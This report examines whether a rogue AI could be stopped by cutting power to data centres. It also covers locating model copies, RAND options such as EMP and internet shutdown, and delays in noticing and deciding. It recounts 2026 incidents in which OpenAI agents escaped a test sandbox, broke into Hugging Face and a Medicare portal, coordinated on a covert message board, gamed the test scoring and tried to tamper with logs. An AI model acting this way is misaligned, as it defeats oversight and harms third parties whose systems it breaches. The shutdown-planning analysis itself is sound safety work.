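Cutting the grid would do little to a site whose own plant could carry the full load. A gas plant fed by a pipeline has no tank that runs down over two days. Kelly cites an industry figure that pipelines have historically delivered about 99.8% of the gas under firm contract. Stopping such a site means shutting down the plant or closing off its gas. That might be easier than stopping a large diesel site, because one pipeline can feed many turbines, while diesel generators may each have their own tank, as Microsoft's do.

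A data centre in orbit would have no grid connection or fuel deliveries to cut. Its solar panels would power its chips directly, and nobody could enter it to open a breaker. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to launch two prototype satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027. These would be very small next to the sites in Virginia. If larger versions followed, the operator could shut them down by radio as long as they accepted its commands. If the satellites stopped accepting commands, people on the ground could still cut off communication with them, which would isolate the AI but leave it running.

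### When the backup fails by itself

Data centres may be less reliable than all this suggests. Malik's *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, a Bloomberg investigation from August 2026, drew on interviews with more than three dozen power experts. Almost all said the physical stress on AI sites was evident.

Training an AI model strains power equipment because hundreds of thousands of chips can speed up and slow down together within milliseconds. One executive told Malik that a 1-gigawatt site might draw 1.5 gigawatts for a split second. Most power equipment wasn't built for such swings. Several people described small gas engines whose cranks had broken off, and one said that turbines at Colossus had cracked. (xAI's parent company, SpaceX, didn't respond to Malik's questions.) Some of the batteries installed to smooth the swings needed replacing within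 months or even weeks. Cooling systems were also malfunctioning or wearing out early.

Investors usually assume a data centre will run around the clock, but someone involved in financing them told Malik that some were running closer to 80% of the time. That is one anonymous estimate about some sites, but other evidence also suggests that backup power can fail. Uptime Institute said in 2021 that builders had carried out more than 85% of data-centre designs incorrectly, and that human error caused over 70% of downtime. Microsoft's generators run for less than three hours a year, mostly for testing, so two days at full load would be far more than they usually do. In December 2024, a power failure at a single data centre took ChatGPT down for hours, whatever backup the building had.

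A grid cut would stop some sites at once or within the first few hours, when a battery or generator failed, but nobody could know in advance which ones. Even a site that is down 20% of the time is usually running. Training wears the equipment most, so a site that only serves finished models probably strains it less. Operators lose money whenever the chips are idle, and they and the manufacturers are working to fix the faults. Early wear makes backup power less dependable, but it doesn't give anyone a reliable way to stop an AI.

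### What people on the site can do

People inside the building have much better options than people at a distant substation, because they can reach the equipment after the backup supply. Opening the breaker between the grid and the building starts the generators, but opening the breakers between the UPS and the racks, on both power routes, stops the chips immediately. Some sites have small batteries in the racks, and the chips there would keep running until those ran out.

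Staff can also disable the generators before disconnecting the grid, which leaves only the batteries, and the building goes dark within minutes. Cutting off the generators' fuel also works, but more slowly, and if each generator has its own tank, staff may have to visit dozens of them. Disabling the cooling would make the chips slow down and then shut off as they overheated. This may ruin expensive hardware, but it works whatever the source of the electricity.

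| What people do | What still powers the chips | How long the chips run |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the grid at a diesel site | Batteries, then generators | As long as fuel keeps arriving |
| Cut the grid and block fuel deliveries | Batteries, then generators | About 48 hours in the example above |
| Disable the generators, then cut the grid | Batteries | Usually 2 to 10 minutes |
| Cut the grid at a site with its own full-size power plant | The plant | Until someone stops the plant or its fuel |
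| Open the breakers between the UPS and the racks on both routes | Nothing, unless the racks have batteries | They stop at once, or within minutes |

In March 2026, firefighters in the United Arab Emirates shut off both the grid supply and the generators at a burning Amazon data centre. They had an obvious reason to act and access to the equipment. In an AI emergency, access might be harder to get. Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps, with shutdown by the data centre's operator fourth and disconnection from the grid last. They warn that the operator may be unwilling or unreachable, or that someone, or the AI itself, may have compromised the operator's systems. A court order could compel an unwilling operator, but it would take time.

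If the operator cooperates, the building's maintenance staff already have the skills to cut the power. At a Tier III site, they routinely switch off each part of the power system in turn, taking care never to switch off both power routes together. To stop the AI, they would switch off both at once. Every chip in the building would then stop, however capable the model, but copies running elsewhere would carry on.

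## Whether the AI would be in places that people can find and reach

People would have to find any copies of a model in other buildings before they could stop them. The largest AI sites are easy to find, but smaller ones can be much harder, and a single server may be enough to run a model that took thousands of chips to train.

### The largest sites

Training a leading model usually takes a huge number of chips linked by very fast connections. Those chips need a lot of electricity and cooling, which are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first. As of November 2026, it had about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, compared with 946 for Colossus 2 in Tennessee and 824 for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts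 on average.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, studies sites using company announcements and news reports, then satellite images, permits and sometimes drone footage. It often estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. The estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, which is accurate enough if the aim is only to know which buildings to switch off.

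The biggest sites are also getting bigger. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that, if trends hold, the largest training run could within two years use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a unit for comparing AI computing capacity. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 projects announced since early 2021 for campuses of over 100 megawatts. North America accounts for 80% of the power in the 2025 proposals, so if developers build them, a few governments will have physical access to much of the world's largest AI equipment.

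Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. Sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find, and together they can use a lot of power. Governments could probably find more than 44%, because they can demand records from owners and chip sellers, but they would have to start looking before an emergency.

### How much hardware one copy needs

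One example is Mistral Large 4, a model from the French AI company Mistral. According to Gerke's *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor*, it has a trillion *parameters*, the individual numbers in a model's weights, and uses about 49 billion of them at a time. Mistral says it trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, and it planned to publish the weights from the end of October 2026.

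An operator can store each parameter with more or less precision. At 8 bits, each takes one byte. At 4 bits it takes half a byte, usually at some cost in quality. The weights of Large 4 would therefore take up:

8 bits: 1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes

4 bits: 1,000,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes

To run at a good speed, the whole model should fit in the memory of *accelerators*, chips made for this kind of calculation. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, according to ApX, a website that lists what AI models need to run. The number of H200s needed to hold the weights is:

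8 bits: 1,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 7.1, so 8 accelerators

4 bits: 500 ÷ 141 ≈ 3.5, so 4 accelerators

Eight H200s fit in one server. According to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, Mistral's previous large model, with 675 billion parameters, runs on such a server at 8 bits. Large 4 would be a tighter fit, leaving only 128 gigabytes for the working memory that each conversation needs, so the server couldn't handle many users at once. But it would run on less than one four-hundredth of the number of chips that Mistral used for training.

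| Model | Parameters | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits | H200s to hold the weights (8 bits / 4 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | 31 GB | 15.5 GB | 1 / 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | about 120 billion | 120 GB | 60 GB | 1 / 1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | 8 / 4 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 20 / 10 |

A university department, a medium-sized company or anyone able to rent a suitable cloud server could run a copy of Large 4. Such a copy would also be hard to spot from outside because it could run in an ordinary office building, where nobody would notice it on a satellite image. Epoch AI (2026) expects Colossus 2, when finished, to have computing power equal to 1.8 million H100s and use about 1,530 megawatts. At that rate, eight H100s' worth of computing needs about 7 kilowatts. A server full of older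 chips would need somewhat more, but an office building could still supply it.

Home computers can't do this yet. A good gaming graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory, less than a twentieth of what Large 4 needs even at 4 bits. Gemma 4 31B would fit on that card at 4 bits, and gpt-oss-120b would fit in the memory of some expensive desktops and laptops. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, scores 129.4, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 159.4. Someone with one of those computers can therefore run a model that is better than the best-known chatbot of two years ago but well short of this year's leading models.

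The largest open-weight models are becoming too large for a single server. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights alone would fill the memory of ten H200 GPUs.

### Who has the weights

Someone who wants to run a copy also needs the model's weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, so unless the weights leak, those models run only where the companies put them. But anyone can download an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the capabilities index.

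The true gap may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and argues that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests indicate, which would make it seven or eight months. Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. If a closed model were dangerous because of what it could do, people might have less than a year before somebody published a model that could do the same, and switching off the original would not stop the new one. If the danger came from a fault that only the closed model had, the delay would matter much less.

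Publishing a model's weights doesn't let everyone run it at scale. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that this takes specialised chips, which are usually in large clusters and cost more than most people can afford. The authorities can find those clusters and intervene. One server could run a few instances of a dangerous model, which might be enough to break into a computer system, but running a million would take a data centre, which is much easier to find.

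### Many owners, or none

Companies that develop commercial models often don't own the buildings where the models run. Anthropic serves Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of SpaceX's Colossus 2 from June 2026. Anthropic could use software to withdraw Claude from all of these data centers. If Anthropic couldn't or wouldn't, the authorities would have to deal with several owners at once.

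Training can be spread out too. Kryś and colleagues call a training run *distributed* when one organisation coordinates it across several distant sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, partly because it's hard to get enough electricity in one place. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a share of the data, and the copies regularly combine what they have learned. That used to require extremely fast connections, but newer methods can reduce the communication by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet speeds may be enough. Distributed training means there are more buildings to switch off, but one organisation is still in charge and can stop the run.

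In *decentralised training*, many people contribute computers and nobody is in charge. Two startups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have trained models of about 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents. During training, the copies of one of these models, INTELLECT-1, combined their work only once every 38 minutes. The resulting models performed worse than others of the same size, and were a hundredth the size of Large 4. Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that no project had yet become fully decentralised, though decentralised-training startups had raised around $145 million and some had made full decentralisation an explicit goal.

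If decentralised projects succeed, the computers training a model will check one another's work and share instructions directly. When one drops out, the others will reorganise and carry on. Developers are also working on running finished models this way. Kryś and colleagues worry about the loss of "shutdownability", because no single person or company could be told to stop. They expect big companies to stay ahead, since those companies can adopt any useful method that the decentralised projects invent. Even if decentralised models lag behind, they could still become dangerous later.

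### Worms, Bitcoin and very large files

People who doubt that an AI could be unplugged often compare it to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Worms are hard to get rid of because they are tiny and any infected machine can run the whole program. The Slammer worm, which spread around the world within minutes in 2003, was 376 bytes long. If people clean a machine but don't fix the flaw that let the worm in, another infected machine can reinfect it.

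At 4 bits per weight, Large 4 is more than a billion times bigger. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would take about 11 hours to send it, probably to a computer that couldn't run it. A fast link between data centres could send it in under a minute. A large model could therefore spread quickly only among machines with specialised chips, and most of those machines have an owner who pays the electricity bill and might notice that they were busy.

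The comparison works better for small models. Gemma 4 31B would take about 20 minutes to send over the same home connection, and millions of gaming computers might be able to run something like it. As small models improve, these computers could run models with more of the abilities people fear in large ones. In late 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two leading models had success rates above 60% in its tests of the skills needed for self-copying, though it thought attempts to self-copy were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

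Bitcoin, by contrast, survives because thousands of people store its ledger, the record of every payment, and others run the network because it pays. The ledger takes up hundreds of gigabytes, about as much as Large 4 at 4 bits, so file size alone wouldn't prevent a model from surviving in many places, and people would have reasons to keep copies of a useful one. But while an ordinary computer can check Bitcoin's ledger by itself, computers sharing a model too big for any one of them have to exchange data for every token, which is slow over home connections.

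Volunteers can pool enormous amounts of computing power for suitable jobs. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold, had around 280,000 GPUs at its peak. Kryś and colleagues mention it as a precedent but caution that AI is a very different kind of work, so the figure doesn't show how large a model volunteers could run.

The harness is the part of an AI agent that most resembles a computer worm. It is a short program that can switch to another company's model if the first company cuts it off. Thinh Nguyen told USA TODAY that a harness often runs across several computers, so people may have to shut it down in more than one place.

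But a harness can do very little without a model, and using a commercial model usually requires an account and a means of payment. The companies that sell access to models could compare records and all refuse the same customer. They couldn't block an agent that used an open-weight model on a private server, so people would have to find the server.

### If the AI had already spread around the world

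An AI could be hard to reach if it had copied itself so widely that nobody could list the buildings it was running in. Michael Vermeer told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that in discussions of such cases, "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three such options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. The study assumes an AI that threatens the survival of humanity or the government and can keep running without human maintainers.

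The most violent option is an *electromagnetic pulse*, a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded in space. It would create high voltages in wires on the ground and can destroy the electronics attached to them. The pulse would be close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even that many might fail, because a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may be better protected than most buildings. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the effect without trying it.

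The pulse might do more damage to the electricity grid, which would cut off power to the AI but also to everyone else. Other nuclear states would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate. And if the AI had backups or shielded robots, it might recover sooner than the people fighting it, who would have lost their own computers and telephones. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

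A worldwide internet shutdown would try to keep the AI from spreading further and its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The largest network companies could withdraw the routes by which other networks reach them. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a clever AI might find other routes.
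- The operators of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch off its 13 root servers. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the addresses would keep the system working for a while, though most lookups would probably fail after a day. An AI could simply use the numbers.
- People could disconnect the physical links. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private cables and satellites would still carry some.

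All of these would badly disrupt people's lives, because banks, emergency services, traffic control and industrial plants depend on the internet. They would also leave every existing copy of the AI running, and people would have to find and remove the copies without the internet to help them organise.

Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with other AI. "Digital vermin" would spread to the same computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would delete it. Both would have to be very good at breaking into computers, and the hunter/killer might need so much independence to win that people could lose control of it too. Its main advantage is that people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it could steal. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than the other two and would do less damage, but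 nobody has built such a system.

Cutting the power can still be useful. Vermeer left local measures out of his study because he was looking for worldwide ones, but he says that when people can identify specific targets, cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than using a pulse. He also thinks governments could make more use of local and national responses if they agreed on them before a crisis.

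Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, similarly find that shutting down an AI is fairly straightforward if it is only in data centres. They are unsure whether anyone could shut it down if it has spread to personal computers. They suggest further research into options including switching off parts of the grid, electromagnetic weapons and "pervasive cyber weapons", which carry much the same dangers to the public as Vermeer's options.

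They think measures earlier in the sequence would be more useful. Investigators could trace a rogue AI to its hardware, for example through its internet address, though this might be impossible. Cloud companies, banks and online job sites could check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for an AI to rent servers or earn money. These checks would reduce everyone's privacy and cause more inconvenience. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains could have automatic cut-outs so that a malfunctioning AI does less damage before anyone finds it.

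Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates emergencies in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. The first kind needs a response plan, and he divides it by cause. In an *accidental* loss of control, nothing is deliberately resisting. For instance, several AI systems might be reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, and automatic circuit-breakers that separate them may be enough. In an *adversarial* loss of control, an AI is working against the people trying to stop it, so they have to take progressively stronger measures and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat has gone.

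He also ranks the measures in three classes:

| Class | What people would do | Likely harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolate particular systems or, at most, shut down one data centre | Local disruption |
| 1 | Shut down groups of data centres or cloud regions, cut off networks, disable robots | Severe economic damage, possibly including a breakdown of supply chains |
| 2 | Shut down electricity and production over a wide area | Loss of medical care, food and water, probably affecting billions of people |

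Gruetzemacher expects few emergencies between Class 0 and Class 1, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread well beyond two or three. The necessary response would therefore suddenly become much larger. Cutting the power is most useful during what he calls the "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a capable AI has escaped human control but still depends on hardware that people can identify. Later, the AI might be running on consumer devices that a Class 1 shutdown would miss. He also considers a swarm of much weaker AIs that would be easy to stop individually but very difficult to eradicate, because there would be so many of them in so many places.

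The AI could also start again when the power comes back on. Gruetzemacher proposes removing the threat before restoring normal service, or replacing the affected equipment if people can't be sure the threat is gone. That could take a long time, and after a Class 2 shutdown people would go without essential services while they waited.

A response plan is no use when people can't regain control, so he recommends preventing those cases by making it physically harder for an AI to get into such a strong position. His suggestions include giving people a manual way to shut down energy infrastructure quickly, and equipping autonomous machines with hardware that requires authorisation before they can act. If these measures worked, people would have a chance of ending some emergencies that would otherwise have been impossible to recover from, though these would still be extremely damaging.

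## Whether people would notice in time and accept the cost

Even when data-centre staff can reach the right breakers, someone has to tell them to cut the power. In two cases in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any moment, but it took nine days to trace one break-in to them and almost eight weeks to discover the other.

### Adding up the delay

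The time between the start of a harmful activity and the moment it stops has four parts:

total delay = time to notice + time to attribute + time to decide + time to act

People first have to notice that something is wrong, then work out which system is responsible and who runs it. Someone then has to decide to stop the system, perhaps after getting legal authority, and people with access have to carry out the decision. When these steps overlap, the total delay is shorter than the sum of the time each step takes.

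A shutdown prevents the worst harm only if the total delay is shorter than the time the harm takes to become irreversible. Suppose an agent needs 48 hours to copy itself to machines that nobody can find. The staff notice after 12 hours, trace the activity in another 24, decide in 6 and open the breakers in 1:

12 + 24 + 6 + 1 = 43 hours

They succeed with five hours to spare. If the police had to do it from outside, by cutting the grid supply and blocking fuel deliveries to a diesel site, the last step alone would take about 48 hours:

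12 + 24 + 6 + 48 = 90 hours

Access to the building matters a lot here, but once staff have it, a faster switch would save them an hour at most, because nearly all of their delay comes before anyone touches the equipment.

### Nine days to trace an attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers. The test, called ExploitGym, ran in a closed-off environment with some of the usual safeguards disabled. On 8 July agents got out onto the internet and looked for material that would help them pass. According to OpenAI's technical report, they first ran their own commands on the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

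Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert pointed OpenAI to odd activity on its internal systems, but nothing yet suggested a connection with Hugging Face. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face about them on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

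Nine days is more than 16 times as long as the agents had needed to spread through Hugging Face's systems. For at least part of that time, Hugging Face knew about the attack but couldn't switch off the model behind it, while OpenAI could have but didn't know the model was responsible.

OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it wasn't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Late on 4 July the agents overloaded a shared software service, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked some of the routes the agents had used and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7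 July, but the agents were on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

The June alarm is the hardest case for anyone who relies on an off switch. The agents had taken over the service only the day before, and responders identified the test responsible and could have stopped it, but decided not to. A rule that staff must stop first and investigate afterwards would have helped, though perhaps not enough, because a pause that ends before people understand what happened may only postpone the problem. OpenAI did intervene on 5 July, and the agents found another way out within three days.

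Outside reviewers confirmed how quickly the agents worked. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated on the message board over several days. Greenblatt's summary (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200. The agents found a general way to cheat at the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, partly by trying to tamper with logs. Successful tampering could have delayed people in both noticing the hack and attributing it.

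The reviewers can't determine why OpenAI took so long to make the connection. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the record of the following week is mostly OpenAI's own. One likely reason for the delay is the amount of material. In an August letter to OpenAI, State Attorneys General (2026) quoted a statement that the company's tests produce "such enormous amounts of data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up".

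OpenAI moved quickly once it had made the connection. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six sets of programs the agents had created and removed 22 administrator accounts. Later that day OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and restricted the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible and locked down the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and running of the main model and of others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more little-used version from the same family, so even a developer that wanted to stop its own models needed nine days to find every version.

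None of the steps OpenAI lists in its response involved cutting the power. It had more precise tools, and a power cut would have interrupted unrelated research and might have damaged evidence. Cutting the power to the agents on 11 July would probably have ended the attack, although programs they had planted on Hugging Face's servers could have kept running without new instructions.

Another shutdown may also have been quick once the owner knew what was happening. OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki as a message board. When the moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page (Fortune, 2026). The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers who uncovered the case inferred that OpenAI had found the agents and shut them down.

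### Twelve weeks before the victim heard

The second break-in was smaller and took much longer to come to light. An internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States, the date OpenAI gives), it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

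OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company started looking because of another break-in, at Hugging Face. OpenAI waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. After a weekend, the agency's staff confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a security flaw.

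The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) adds that the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

| Step | Hugging Face, from 11 July | Medicare portal, from 19 June |
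|---|---|---|
| Notice | By 16 July: up to 5 days | By 12 August: up to 54 days |
| Attribute | 20 July: 4 more days | No extra time, since OpenAI found it in its own records |
| Decide to act or to tell the victim | Same day | 10 September: 29 more days |
| Act | First steps within hours, last model version shut down on 29 July: 9 more days | Agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September: 5 more days |
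| Total | 18 days | 88 days |

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports how Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the 29-day delay at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the people affected, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

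By August, a power cut would apparently have achieved nothing, since OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no sign of continuing access. The harm was small because the data consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The same delay could have been disastrous after a theft of model weights, or after an agent had copied itself elsewhere.

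Companies can shorten the delay, but it costs money. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on its search for past incidents, in which AI models running on about 7,000 GPUs review 50 petabytes of data. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. It now also monitors models in real time during training, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. Kwon said this let OpenAI warn the state government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

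That is much shorter than the 83 days between the Medicare break-in and the email, but still longer than the 13 hours the agents needed at Hugging Face, though OpenAI may stop an agent well before warning anyone. Under the company's newer rule, staff must pause the activity if they have not dismissed an alert within 30 minutes. This could bring the delay below 13 hours if the monitor recognises the danger, but it would not help with an AI whose owner had no such monitor.

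### When nobody knows who is attacking

At Hugging Face, two companies that both wanted the truth compared what they had found. A government facing a larger attack might have no such help and might be tempted to blame another country. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on this problem. RAND ran the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with different people each time.

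Each run was a two-hour discussion. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts at RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group was all officials.

In the first of two turns, participants learned that a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had established that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goal.

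The participants couldn't settle on a response in the first turn because the right one depended on who the attacker was. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war, and the United States should prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the United States should build a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States needed China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. It could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its close cooperation, so wrongly blaming China could make an enemy of its most useful partner.

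Some measures made sense no matter who was attacking. Participants suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. This is encouraging for people who favour a quick shutdown, since officials can isolate data centres before they know who is behind the attack, though they still need to know which ones to suspect.

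The participants didn't know that, and they were unsure what else to unplug. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is far too general to identify which machines to turn off. In all four runs they doubted that the United States could shut down robots, vehicles and control systems on a large scale. Private companies own most such machines, and some of the makers are abroad. A few participants thought the machines would need built-in physical off switches, in case an attacker had taken over the software. One group noted that a rogue AI might also have compromised the telephone networks that officials would use to organise the shutdown.

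By the second turn, many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. They wanted ways to counterattack, from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two runs, some participants wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

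An exercise like this can't show how likely such an attack is. RAND's team chose a severe scenario, changed it slightly between runs and gave participants two hours with no preparation. The exercise is better evidence about readiness, since people with relevant experience kept asking for plans and tools they didn't think existed. It may have been too easy in one respect, because the organisers told participants the answer a week into the scenario, two days less than OpenAI took to recognise its own agents.

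### What stopping costs

Officials and companies must also be willing to pay for a shutdown. If they weigh it purely by expected harm, stopping a system is worthwhile when:

probability that it is dangerous × harm that stopping it would prevent > cost of stopping it

Suppose an AI, if dangerous, would do $1 billion of harm unless people stopped it. If stopping it costs $10 million, doing so is worthwhile when the chance that it is dangerous is above 1%. If so many businesses rely on it that stopping it costs $500 million, the chance has to be above 50%. Finding evidence for a 50% chance usually takes longer than for a 1% chance, so dependence on an AI also slows the decision to stop it. A small chance of a large enough harm, such as the deaths of millions of people, would still justify a very expensive shutdown, but those in charge would have to believe the danger was real.

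The Medicare portal was easy to close. Researchers used it, but the government already had a newer, better-protected website for public data. KBIA reports that officials closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. RAND's participants faced much harder choices. They knew the emergency measures they wanted would do a lot of economic and social damage, but not how much. In all four runs, they wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care.

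OpenAI's July shutdown was cheap too, at least in lost sales. The main model was a research prototype that only a few employees used and that the company had never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part in the break-in, though in a test version with fewer safeguards. Withdrawing the commercial version from customers would have cost much more. OpenAI's conduct therefore shows that a company will shut down a model it can easily do without once it has strong evidence against it, but we can infer less from it about what a company would do if it merely suspected its best-selling model.

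Anthropic suspended two commercial models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, on the day the US government imposed export controls on them. Nobody had to discover a danger or trace it, so those two parts of the delay were zero, and the legal order left the company little to decide. Customers could also switch to Anthropic's other models. This is the best evidence that a company can stop a widely used model within a day when it has to, but it doesn't show that the company would do so on its own initiative.

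Users can object to losing an AI model even when they have a substitute. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner and protested. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI wasn't responding to an emergency, so it had little reason to refuse, and users might have accepted the loss if they had thought GPT-4o was dangerous. But they would have had to trust the company's word, and in a real emergency the evidence might be no better than the alarm that OpenAI's staff dismissed in June 2026.

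Switching off an AI also tends to become more disruptive over time. People can stop using a new model in its first week with little trouble, but after a year of good service they may have rebuilt their work around it and stopped maintaining the alternatives. A dangerous AI that behaved well for that year, whether deliberately or by chance, would be much harder to switch off.

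## Who could order a power cut, and what proposed shutdown laws would change

If a company can't or won't switch off its own dangerous AI, a government might try to cut the electricity instead. Jeff Colgan and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this fast enough. Colgan directs Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, which studies the politics of energy.

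Their finding covers only US authority over places where leading models are in use, and only systems that couldn't quickly set themselves up somewhere else. They say some agents can apparently move to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to stop those agents. They also exclude cases in which a person misuses an AI or a system breaks down, because the authorities can then order an owner to act.

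In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues consider a more ordinary case, in which a moderately dangerous AI is running on identifiable hardware and its developer can't shut it down. The law matters most in such a case because officials would still worry about lawsuits.

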